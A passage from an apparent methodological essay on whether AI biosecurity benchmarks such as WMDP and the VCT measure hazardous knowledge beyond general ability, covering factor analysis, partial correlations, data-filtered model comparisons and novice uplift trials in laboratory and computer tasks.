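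Marking can introduce a more direct shared error. In the Beam comparison, the same three AI models marked World Class Biology and the DNA-screening task, and all three were also among the 13 models tested. If these models give higher marks to answers written in their own style, they will raise their own scores on both tests and make the tests agree more. Reflection's report doesn't establish that this happened. An evaluator can check by having experts re-mark a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, or by using different markers for the two tests. The VCT and HPCT avoid this problem because a program compares each answer with a fixed key. But both keys can contain the same mistake if the two teams relied on the same faulty protocol. A leak of both tests into training data would also raise their scores together.

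Using tests from separate teams reduces these risks, but it matters which tests each team writes. If one team writes both virology tests and another writes both cyber tests, each team's habits will raise the correlation between its two tests and make the evidence for the construct look too strong. It is safer for one team to write both multiple-choice tests and another to write both agent tests, because shared habits then raise the same-format correlations and make the matrix harder to pass. Four separate teams would be better still, but more expensive.

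Comparing two versions of a test that differ only slightly in answer format is not enough to check whether different hazard tests agree. Meta wrote one of its biology tests in two versions, one with a single correct option per question and the other with several, and both ranked the four models in the same order. This is useful evidence that the scoring rule didn't determine the ranking. But the same group designed both versions and both list the options, so the matching rankings are little evidence of whether the models could diagnose a problem without being shown the answer.

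## Testing whether hazard scores measure more than general ability

Scores on two virology tests can correlate just because both reflect the models' general ability. Evaluators therefore also need discriminant evidence, especially evidence that a hazard test measures more than general ability. Across many benchmarks, a single statistical dimension, which researchers call the general ability factor, accounts for most of the differences between AI models' scores.

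### WMDP and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether tests presented as safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. This sum, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, was each model's capability score. They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety benchmark.

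On WMDP, the study gave models lower safety scores for more correct answers, so a high score meant little hazardous knowledge. The correlation between these safety scores and capability was −0.875 in biology, −0.811 in chemistry and −0.860 in cybersecurity. Accuracy is the reverse of the safety score, so it correlated positively with capability, at 0.81 to 0.88. The correlations with estimated training compute were about as strong.

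For comparison, if one component accounts for 71 percent of the variance in twelve benchmarks, a benchmark's correlation with that component is typically about √0.71, or 0.84. WMDP therefore correlated with general capability about as strongly as the benchmarks used to define that capability did.

Those models are now old, but a larger group shows the same pattern. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit institute Ai2, analysed 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, using a form of item response theory that allows for several abilities at once. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. WMDP, again with right answers counted against the model, correlated −0.89 with reasoning and only 0.21 with safety. Four of the six benchmarks designed to measure reasoning correlated with it more weakly than WMDP did. However, WMDP was the only test of hazardous knowledge among the 16,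 so the analysis had little chance of finding a separate dimension for such knowledge. The models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Two readings of the same correlation

Ren and colleagues conclude that a model's potential for weaponization rises as it becomes more capable. This is plausible because a larger model trained on more text learns more about almost everything, including microbiology and software flaws. On this reading, WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, and more capable models have more of it.

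Alternatively, WMDP may add little to what general benchmarks already measure. Careful reading, general science knowledge and skill at eliminating wrong options also help a model answer its questions. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of believing that two constructs differ because they have different names.

Ren and colleagues suspect this fallacy in several other safety tests. Researchers have used QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, to study the supervision of AI systems. Its scores correlated 88.8 percent with general capability, and Ren and colleagues concluded that it offers little insight beyond that. The correlation for WMDP's biology questions was almost the same size, but in that case they concluded that dangerous knowledge grows with capability. They reached different conclusions because they made different assumptions about what the two tests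 contain. Their assumption about WMDP may be right, but the correlation is not evidence for it.

Suppose pupils aged six to sixteen all take the same chemistry exam and the same French exam. Their scores will correlate strongly because older pupils know more of both subjects. This correlation doesn't mean that the chemistry exam tests French, nor does it show that the exam tests chemistry well. To find out what it tests, a school would need pupils who had studied one subject and not the other. General-purpose models present the same problem because their hazardous knowledge and general ability grow together. More capable models may also know more hazardous biology even if the benchmark questions mostly measure their other strengths.

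A weaker correlation with general ability can come from refusals rather than from what models know. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions in the sample. It could therefore score at most 33.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A few such models would lower the correlation between accuracy and general ability, and the test would appear to measure something distinct when the difference actually came from the models' willingness to answer.

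### Holding general ability constant

A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of equal general ability. In this invented example, two hazard tests correlate 0.90 with each other, and they correlate 0.88 and 0.92 with a general ability score. The partial correlation is

(0.90 − 0.88 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.92²)) = 0.090 / 0.186, or about 0.49.

General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.88 × 0.92, or 0.81. The observed correlation of 0.90 is 0.09 higher, and the denominator rescales this excess to the variation that general ability does not explain.

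With 29 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.73, and it would be wider if many of the models belonged to the same families. The interval excludes zero, so the tests probably share something that this general-ability score doesn't capture, but the shared part could be small or large.

A partial correlation of 0.49 means that the tests share about 24 percent (0.49 squared) of the variation left after removing general ability. The test that correlates 0.88 with general ability has 23 percent of its variation left, so the shared part is only about 5 percent of its total variation.

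Noise in the general ability score alone can create such a remainder. Measurement error weakens the score's correlation with the hazard tests, so holding the score constant removes too little of the effect of general ability. If the score has a reliability of 0.90, the correction is to divide the product 0.88 × 0.92 by 0.90. This raises the correlation expected from general ability from 0.81 to 0.90, and the partial correlation falls from 0.49 to almost zero. With a reliability of 0.97, the partial correlation would still be about 0.41. Evaluators should therefore average many benchmarks to measure general ability, and report how reliable the average is.

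Controlling for general ability can remove too much. The twelve benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used include MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Holding constant a general score that includes such questions also removes some biology knowledge, so the remainder understates what a virology test measures. A general score without biology benchmarks avoids this.

Even a large, precisely estimated partial correlation between two virology tests, controlling for general ability, might not reflect virology knowledge. It may come from a shared format, which a multitrait-multimethod matrix can reveal, or from models that refuse questions on both tests. Repeating the calculation with a cyber test in place of one of the virology tests would help check this. If the partial correlation is still about 0.49, it is not specific to virology.

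### How dominant the general factor is

Factor analysis extends this reasoning to a whole set of tests. It is used to find a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that could reproduce the correlations between the tests. Each test has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If one factor accounted for all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. Correlations above that product suggest a further factor.

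Researchers usually use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the matching factor in random data with the same number of models and tests. Defining a separate factor for hazardous biology also requires several tests, usually at least three, so a study with only one biology hazard test can't show that no such factor exists.

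Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same construct. Individual benchmarks could still partly measure separate skills, because a benchmark with a loading of 0.76 shares only 58 percent of its variance with the factor. The other 42 percent is a mixture of error and whatever is particular to that benchmark.

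In their own tests, they adapted Raven's matrices, a well-known test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns. Scores on the image version correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, but only 0.09 with the average of general benchmarks. A virology test with results like these would have strong discriminant evidence. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99.

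It is also unclear what the general factor means. Kearns studied 19 tasks from one large benchmark and kept five factors. The largest accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance, and model size explained about 47 percent of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Size explains much of why scores rise together but far from all of it, since the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size from each task.

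The factor's dominance also depends on how researchers scale the scores. In the same study, Kearns converted the scores with an S-shaped curve like those used in item response theory, and the largest factor's share fell from 72 to 41 percent. The share fell whether or not the analysis included model size. In the study of a different leaderboard described below, a similar conversion made the largest factor more dominant. An evaluator should therefore try more than one scale before concluding that general ability explains nearly everything.

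Kearns treats model size as a cause of several abilities, each of which it may raise by a different amount, rather than subtracting the effect of size from scores. This suits hazard tests better, because subtraction also discards the virology knowledge that larger models have learned.

### What 29 models can detect

When a study finds only one factor, the abilities may be inseparable, or the study may have had too few models to separate them. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) uses a simulation to distinguish between these explanations. It analyses 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject groups.

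If the subjects drew on different abilities, the same models should tend to succeed on questions from the same subject. But subject labels explained only 3.5 percent of the main variation in how models answered, close to the average of 3.1 percent in simulated data where all answers depended on a single ability.

They then simulated 29 models with two or three distinct abilities and varied how strongly those abilities correlated. When the correlation was 0.8, the statistic based on subject labels detected the difference in 79 percent of the simulated datasets, but at 0.9 it did so in only about a third. The statistic would therefore probably have detected clearly distinct abilities in the real data, but it could have missed closely related ones.

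Sharma and colleagues did reject a single ability using another statistic, the typical correlation between models' accuracy in two subjects. It was 0.43, and fewer than 1 percent of the single-ability simulations produced a value that low. They infer that models' rankings shift somewhat between subjects. This result is hard to reconcile with the statistic based on subject labels, which should also have detected abilities distinct enough to produce a correlation of 0.43. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the simulations grouped the eight subjects into two or three broad abilities, while the real differences may be narrower.

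This problem is harder for hazard evaluators because scores on virology troubleshooting and ordinary biology could easily correlate at 0.9 or more among general-purpose models. A study of 29 models would then usually fail to distinguish the two abilities. Before collecting any scores, an evaluator can run the same kind of simulation with the planned number of models and questions. If the study would detect a separate ability in only a third of simulations, failing to find one is little evidence that none exists.

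### Testing distinctness by prediction

Another approach is to test whether a separate ability helps predict results held out of the analysis. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* did this for pairs of benchmarks, using the answers of 53 models. For each pair, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether they were right, once assuming that each model had a single ability for both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

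WMDP was the study's only test of weapons-related knowledge. The researchers grouped it under "unsafe behavior" with two sets of questions written by language models, one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one on risks from advanced AI.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
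| One "unsafe behavior" and one capability benchmark | 0.016 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

The "unsafe behavior" tests were about as hard to separate from capability tests as reasoning tests were from one another. The method can detect large differences, as the last row shows for over-refusal benchmarks, which penalize models for rejecting harmless requests. But the "unsafe behavior" figure averages three very different tests, so it doesn't show how separable WMDP is by itself.

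The overlap also appears outside hazard tests. In the same study, benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. The study's correlations don't control for general ability, and the researchers suggest doing so in future work by removing the main component of the benchmark scores.

A hazard evaluator could use the researchers' simpler check, which compares a benchmark's average correlation with others in its own category to its average correlation with those in a rival category. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a test of social bias, had an average correlation with reasoning tests 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. For a virology test, the evaluator would compare its correlations with other virology tests to its correlations with general science tests. The researchers have released their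 models' scores, so an evaluator could run the virology tests on some of the same models and reuse the rest of the data.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that a factor analysis and a prediction test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same benchmarks. The study used a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, none of them a hazard test. Four were economic benchmarks, meant to represent paid professional work or tasks with software tools. The main analysis covered 96 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and cut-offs before the analysis.

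The factor analysis found no separate economic factor. The second factor had a value of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 set by random data of the same size. Most leading developers don't publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release date as a substitute. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, and the result held after Zhu removed its effect.

In the prediction test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. Using three factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), with each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1.

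The disagreement arises partly because parallel analysis retains a new factor only if it explains a good deal of variance, whereas a prediction test can detect a small improvement. Zhu therefore recommends running both tests and stating which one a benchmark passed.

The gain is weaker evidence of a distinct economic ability than it looks. It appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed with decision-tree methods. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by an average of 0.048, slightly more than for the economic ones. The average of all scores evidently leaves out some useful information, but that information is not specific to economic work.

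To build this comparison into the test, a hazard evaluator can predict VCT scores from a general average, then add scores from another virology test and check how much the prediction improves. Repeating this with a cyber test instead shows how much adding any hazard test improves the prediction. Only the difference between the two gains is evidence of a virology ability. Leaving out all the virology tests at once would show how much of the VCT score general benchmarks alone can predict. Zhu describes the equivalent test for the economic benchmarks as sharper but did not run it.

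None of these studies included the VCT, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test or ABC-Bench. The evidence of overlap with general ability therefore comes from WMDP, whose questions most resemble an ordinary science exam. Tests of practical skill might overlap less, but nobody can infer that from their content.

### Which claims need discriminant evidence

Some uses of a hazard score don't require discriminant evidence. If a model gives a beginner correct advice on a failed virology experiment, the advice is equally useful whether the model is good at virology in particular or at everything. So a developer can't dismiss a high score by showing that it reflects general ability.

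A score used only to flag models for closer examination can also tolerate a large overlap with general ability. If a developer uses a virology test this way, a generally capable model that exceeds the threshold deserves examination anyway, and a false alarm takes some expert time. If the overlap were complete, though, a general benchmark would flag the same models with less effort. The score should therefore still reflect specialised knowledge. The virology test is most useful for a model that is mediocre overall but has had extra training in biology, because a general benchmark would miss it.

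The claim that a developer has removed a specific danger is much harder to support, because a hazard score can also fall when a model gets worse at everything. The developer has to show that hazardous knowledge fell while general ability and knowledge of harmless biology stayed nearly the same. Unlearning failed this check in the tests by Li and colleagues, because scores on an ordinary virology exam also fell.

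A test that correlates strongly with general ability across models can still be useful for such before-and-after comparisons. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities, depends on both calibration and accuracy. Across chat models it correlated 95.5 percent with accuracy, so it is a misleading way to compare their calibration. But if researchers apply two calibration techniques to the same model, accuracy may hardly change, and a difference in Brier score can then reflect calibration. Similarly, WMDP may be a poor way to compare the hazardous knowledge of two general-purpose models and still detect the removal of that knowledge from one of them.

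When a developer compares successive models, the evidence needed depends on the claim. A sufficiently precise test is enough to show that a new model answers more virology questions correctly than the last one. But if the developer claims that the model's virology skill has grown faster than its other skills, it has to show that the increase exceeds what the rise in general ability predicts. This second claim matters for deciding whether to strengthen biological safeguards in particular or all safeguards.

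### Models that separate knowledge from ability

Adding more general-purpose models is an inefficient way to get discriminant evidence. If general ability and hazardous biology knowledge have a correlation of 0.95 among such models, only 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, of the variation in biology knowledge is independent of general ability. The information available for separating the effects of the two is proportional to the number of models multiplied by this share. Thirty general-purpose models would therefore provide about as much information as three models in which the two varied independently.

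A developer trains two models in the same way, but removes text about dangerous biology from the training data of one, called the filtered model. The two models should have similar general ability and differ mainly in what they know about that subject. Narrow training instead gives a model extra knowledge of biology without making it much better at other things.

| Change to the model | If the test measures hazardous biology | If the test measures general ability |
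|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology removed from the training data | The score falls, while mathematics and coding scores stay level | The score stays level |
| Extra training in biology only | The score rises more than mathematics and coding scores | The score stays about level |
| A larger model with more training of every kind | The score rises | The score rises |

The last row describes most new models, and it is the only one in which both interpretations predict the same result.

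Even one pair of models can be informative. In an invented example, an unfiltered model scores 60 percent on a virology test and 55 percent on a mathematics test, while an otherwise identical filtered model scores 40 and 54 percent. The virology score falls by 19 points more than the mathematics score. If each test has 400 unrelated questions, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, even without comparing the models question by question, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 29 points. General ability can't explain a difference this large if the mathematics test measures it fairly.

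However, the interval accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, so the developer should train several pairs. A small model may also know too little for filtering to matter. If both models in a pair score near chance on the virology test, comparing them can't show what the test measures.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and these models scored lower on WMDP than an unfiltered model of the same design. At least part of a WMDP score therefore depends on having learned biology. This supports the view that more capable models score higher partly because they have learned more, which correlations among general-purpose models could not establish.

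The choice of control test determines how specific the conclusion can be. If virology scores fall and mathematics scores don't, the virology test measures some kind of biology, but perhaps only textbook material. The evaluator should therefore also include a test of ordinary biology with a similar format and difficulty. A filter may remove some harmless biology too, which would lower both biology scores. The virology score then has to fall clearly more than the ordinary biology score to count as evidence that the test measures hazardous knowledge in particular.

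If the extra biology text used in narrow training includes exam questions, the model may learn the exam format along with the subject. A second model trained on the same number of exam questions about, say, geology would show how much of the gain comes from the format. Evaluators shouldn't create a more dangerous model just to validate a test. They can train the model on text about a harmless stand-in organism instead.

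Safety-trained models are a poor substitute for models trained on filtered data, because a model that refuses hazardous questions but answers mathematics questions has the same pattern of scores as a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge.

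## Testing predictions with people and laboratory work

Comparing benchmark scores doesn't involve the people a model is supposed to help. Only the last prediction in the virology network included them. If it is correct, people working with a higher-scoring model should make fewer errors on the steps that the questions cover. Researchers can test this on harmless versions of those steps in an uplift trial, which measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance.

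### Substitute outcomes

A substitute outcome is something researchers can observe and use in place of an outcome they can't. Success at a harmless step can be a substitute or the true criterion, depending on the claim. Beginners' success at growing cells is the criterion for the claim that a model helps beginners grow cells, but only a substitute for the claim that the model makes a biological attack more likely. Its value as a substitute depends on how closely the harmless step resembles the dangerous one, and on whether that step is what stops attackers.

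A substitute can overstate or understate risk. A trial might show that a model helps beginners grow cells, but that help adds little risk if the attackers who matter fail for lack of materials. Or the tasks might be so hard that beginners fail with or without the model, even though it would help someone with two years of training. SecureBio warns that people may read such a result as showing no risk when the study was unable to detect the risk.

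### The wet-laboratory trial

Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare and mostly had ten participants or fewer. In 2025 the research organization Active Site ran a much larger one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

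Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

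The team preregistered completion of all three middle tasks as the main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended, but before learning who was in which group.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
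| Measuring volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, is 0.79, so people with models succeeded slightly less often. The interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter, or could have more than doubled it.

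The evidence of a benefit is strongest for growing cells. The difference of 13.6 points just missed significance (one-sided P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models (79.7 percent) and 40 of 64 without (62.5 percent; P = 0.025). But attendance came after the random assignment, so the people who kept coming may have differed between the groups. The team also didn't correct for testing several tasks. In a separate analysis of all 153 participants, people with models also did better, succeeding about six days sooner on average.

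Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted successive steps and an early lead would carry over to later ones. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish it.

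### What the trial could have detected

Before the trial, the team expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core workflow. About 75 people per group would have given a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and at low success rates a group of this size produces only a few successes.

With a baseline success rate of 6.6 percent, the rate with models would have had to reach roughly 20 percent for a one-sided test to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. That is a difference of 13.4 percentage points, or about 2.5 times the standard error of 5.4 points. The team used a stricter exact test, so the required rate is slightly higher. Hong and colleagues estimated that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

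A useful amount of help could easily produce a difference that small. If a beginner has a 40 percent chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and a model raises each chance to 50 percent, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4 to 12.5 percent. A trial of this size would fail to detect this increase about two times in three.

The result is still evidence against very large effects. The upper end of the interval, 2.62 times 6.6 percent, is about 17 percent, far below the 40 percent the team had planned for. An evaluator who had predicted from the models' benchmark scores that most beginners would complete the workflow would have to give up that prediction, but the result is consistent with a predicted doubling of the completion rate.

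### Novices at a computer

In the same month, researchers at SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which had a very different result. They gave biology novices questions and tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background worked through six written tests over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The tests were the VCT, the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World Class Biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks from ABC-Bench and a long virology design test. Each of them worked under only one condition and usually did one task, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

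Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. The benefit for growing cells in the laboratory trial, also expressed as an odds ratio, was 1.8.

Scores rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent on VCT, from 10.4 to 41.3 percent on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, and from 16.7 to 77.8 percent on ABC-Bench's task of designing DNA fragments. Novices with models beat experts without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

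The one exception was the long virology test, where novices scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant, but not the models, the published paper the task was based on. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

The study is weak evidence about what benchmarks measure because its outcome is the benchmark score itself. A novice who copies a model's answer to a VCT question gets the same mark as the model, even if the question has nothing to do with success in a laboratory. The study therefore shows that people can get useful answers from models, but not that the scores predict anything outside the tests.

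### Why the results differ

A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the studies also differ in task length, how people used the models and what counted as success.

In the laboratory trial, models seem to have helped with growing cells, a manual task, but not with assembling DNA, which starts with choosing the right DNA fragments from a list of sequences. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poor manual skill had been the main obstacle, because models should then have helped most with the parts of the work that people do at a computer.

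Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people in the model group had failed. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. But many of them had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. The new count goes by each person's last attempt:

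| What happened in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable design but did not produce the correct DNA | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable design, 12 succeeded (41 percent) and 17 failed. The other 48 of the 65 people who failed did not have a workable design. Some of those 48 might also have failed at the manual work, so 17 is a lower limit on how many lacked the skill. Still, bad advice evidently stopped many people before their manual skill mattered.

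Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people group together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the internet group grew cells without instruction. But growing a standard cell line in a well-equipped laboratory is weak evidence about more delicate work.

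The laboratory tasks took days or weeks, and one mistake could ruin an attempt. Participants could not start on the virus until they had grown cells successfully, and the RNA task only became available in the 23rd session. Some participants may therefore have failed because they ran out of time. Long tasks also leave fewer successes to compare, which makes the same amount of help harder to detect.

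Participants in both studies got less help from the models than the models could have provided. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3 percent, while a model working alone scored 49.2 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this doesn't show that heavier use is useless, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so the problem may shrink even if users don't change.

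Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, using technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not notice those details or recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their high scores on the VCT and on tests of laboratory protocols and DNA assembly, yet the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. High scores on experts' questions did not guarantee good advice on a beginner's questions, even for work at a computer.

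Based on the transcripts, the most convincing explanation for the DNA task results is the advice people received and how they used it. The transcripts provide less evidence about the virus and RNA tasks, where few people in either group succeeded.

### A robot in place of the novice

In ABC-Bench's laboratory check, a robot assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, with little human involvement. Liu and colleagues asked one model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, to write the robot's programs. A human assistant showed the model the supplier's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot, and told it where the materials were. When an error stopped a program from running, the assistant passed on the error message but did not suggest a correction. The model usually fixed the error on the first try.

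The model did better in the laboratory than in the benchmark's simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it did not always check its work in the simulator, while in the laboratory it received error messages until the program ran. A benchmark can therefore underestimate what a model achieves in practice, and the DNA task with novices suggests that it can also overestimate it, depending on what happens after the model's first answer.

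By the exact method, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 percent. The experiments also used a commercial kit with the supplier's own test DNA, which should work for anyone who follows the instructions. Most importantly, the experiments involved only one model, so they don't show whether models with higher ABC-Bench scores would do better in the laboratory.

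### Counting models instead of participants

The laboratory trial has the same limitation, despite its 153 participants. To validate a benchmark, an evaluator has to compare models' scores with how often people succeed when using them. Each model provides one score and one success rate, so the sample size for this comparison is the number of models. Recruiting 10,000 people to use the same model would measure its success rate very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether people succeed more often with higher-scoring models.

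The trial doesn't isolate the effect of any single model. Participants could switch between models from three developers or use several at once, and two new models became available during the last weeks. The trial therefore compares access to a group of models with no access, which is closer to one data point than to 153.

Even with a handful of models, the estimated correlation between benchmark scores and success rates is imprecise. If the correlation is 0.90 across five models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Testing more participants per model helps up to a point by reducing the error in each success rate. Suppose the true success rates of different models have a standard deviation of 10 points around 60 percent. With 50 people per model, the error has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and even a perfect benchmark would correlate only about 0.82 with the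 observed rates. With 200 people per model, the limit is about 0.95. Beyond that, learning much more requires testing more models.

Results from trials of particular models also go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. By September 2026, 44 percent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 percent had become much weaker. Findings that models failed at a task were especially likely to disappear. Queen and Zou reran prompts rather than trials with people, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task.

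A trial's age matters less for validating a benchmark than for estimating current risk. The success rate of people using a 2025 model is weak evidence of what people can do with a 2026 model, but an evaluator can still use it to compare benchmark scores with success rates. The evaluator must either have the 2025 model's score on the same benchmark or still be able to run the model to get it.

### Correlates of uplift

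A full trial for every new model would be far too slow and expensive. SecureBio puts the cost of a sufficiently large trial in the millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark, and expects researchers might manage one trial a year. It proposes using a few trials to find benchmark items that predict uplift, then running only those items on new models. It calls these items "correlates of uplift", after "correlates of protection", the immune measurements, such as antibody levels, that vaccine researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

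Researchers start by using the records of a trial to identify the points at which participants failed or succeeded with a model's help, and match each point to benchmark items that test the same ability. If people using model A kept making a certain mistake and people using model B avoided it, then B should do better on the matching items. Differences in uplift between the models should correspond to differences in their scores. Where no item matches a failure, researchers can use the trial to decide what a new item should test.

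The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues already provides part of the evidence for one step, choosing DNA fragments. This is a separate task with a checkable answer, and failure at it explains many of the failures in the trial. Researchers could next test whether models' scores on similar benchmark items predict how often novices choose correctly.

Such a match would also yield a numerical prediction. In the trial, 29 people had a workable design and 12 of them succeeded. Suppose a new model's scores imply that 54 of the 60 people who requested materials would get a workable design. If the additional 25 people succeeded at the same rate, about 22 of the 77 participants would succeed, or 29 percent instead of 16. But people who found a good design despite poor advice were probably more capable than average. If the additional people succeeded only half as often, the figure would be 22 percent.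 A new trial could test either prediction.

These calculations depend on what would have happened with different advice, which nobody observed. A reader of SecureBio's essay made this objection and suggested that the method might work better for individual cases in which a newer model clearly avoids an old mistake. Matching failures to items also involves judgement, so the people who do it should not know how the models scored. Otherwise, they may pick items whose scores fit the prediction.

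An antibody level that predicts protection for one vaccine may not predict it for another that works differently. Similarly, benchmark items that predict how much a model's written advice helps a novice may not predict how much a model helps by watching through a camera or controlling a robot. Researchers would need a new trial whenever the kind of help changes.

### A feasible study with several models

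A study designed to validate a benchmark would spread its participants over many models and use short tasks. One possible version has 400 beginners and four harmless laboratory steps, each short enough for two sessions. The benchmark should cover two of the steps and not the other two, so that the researchers can test whether the benefit is specific to what it measures. There are ten conditions:

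- eight models with widely spaced benchmark scores, including some old and weak ones
- the internet without a model
- a correct protocol written by an expert

Comparing the models with the expert's protocol separates the effect of advice from that of manual skill. If only 45 percent of beginners succeed with correct instructions, a model that helps 43 percent succeed is already giving nearly the best written help possible. Two of the models should have virology scores that are unusually high or low for their general ability, for instance because of extra training on harmless biology, so that the study can separate the effect of virology score from that of general ability.

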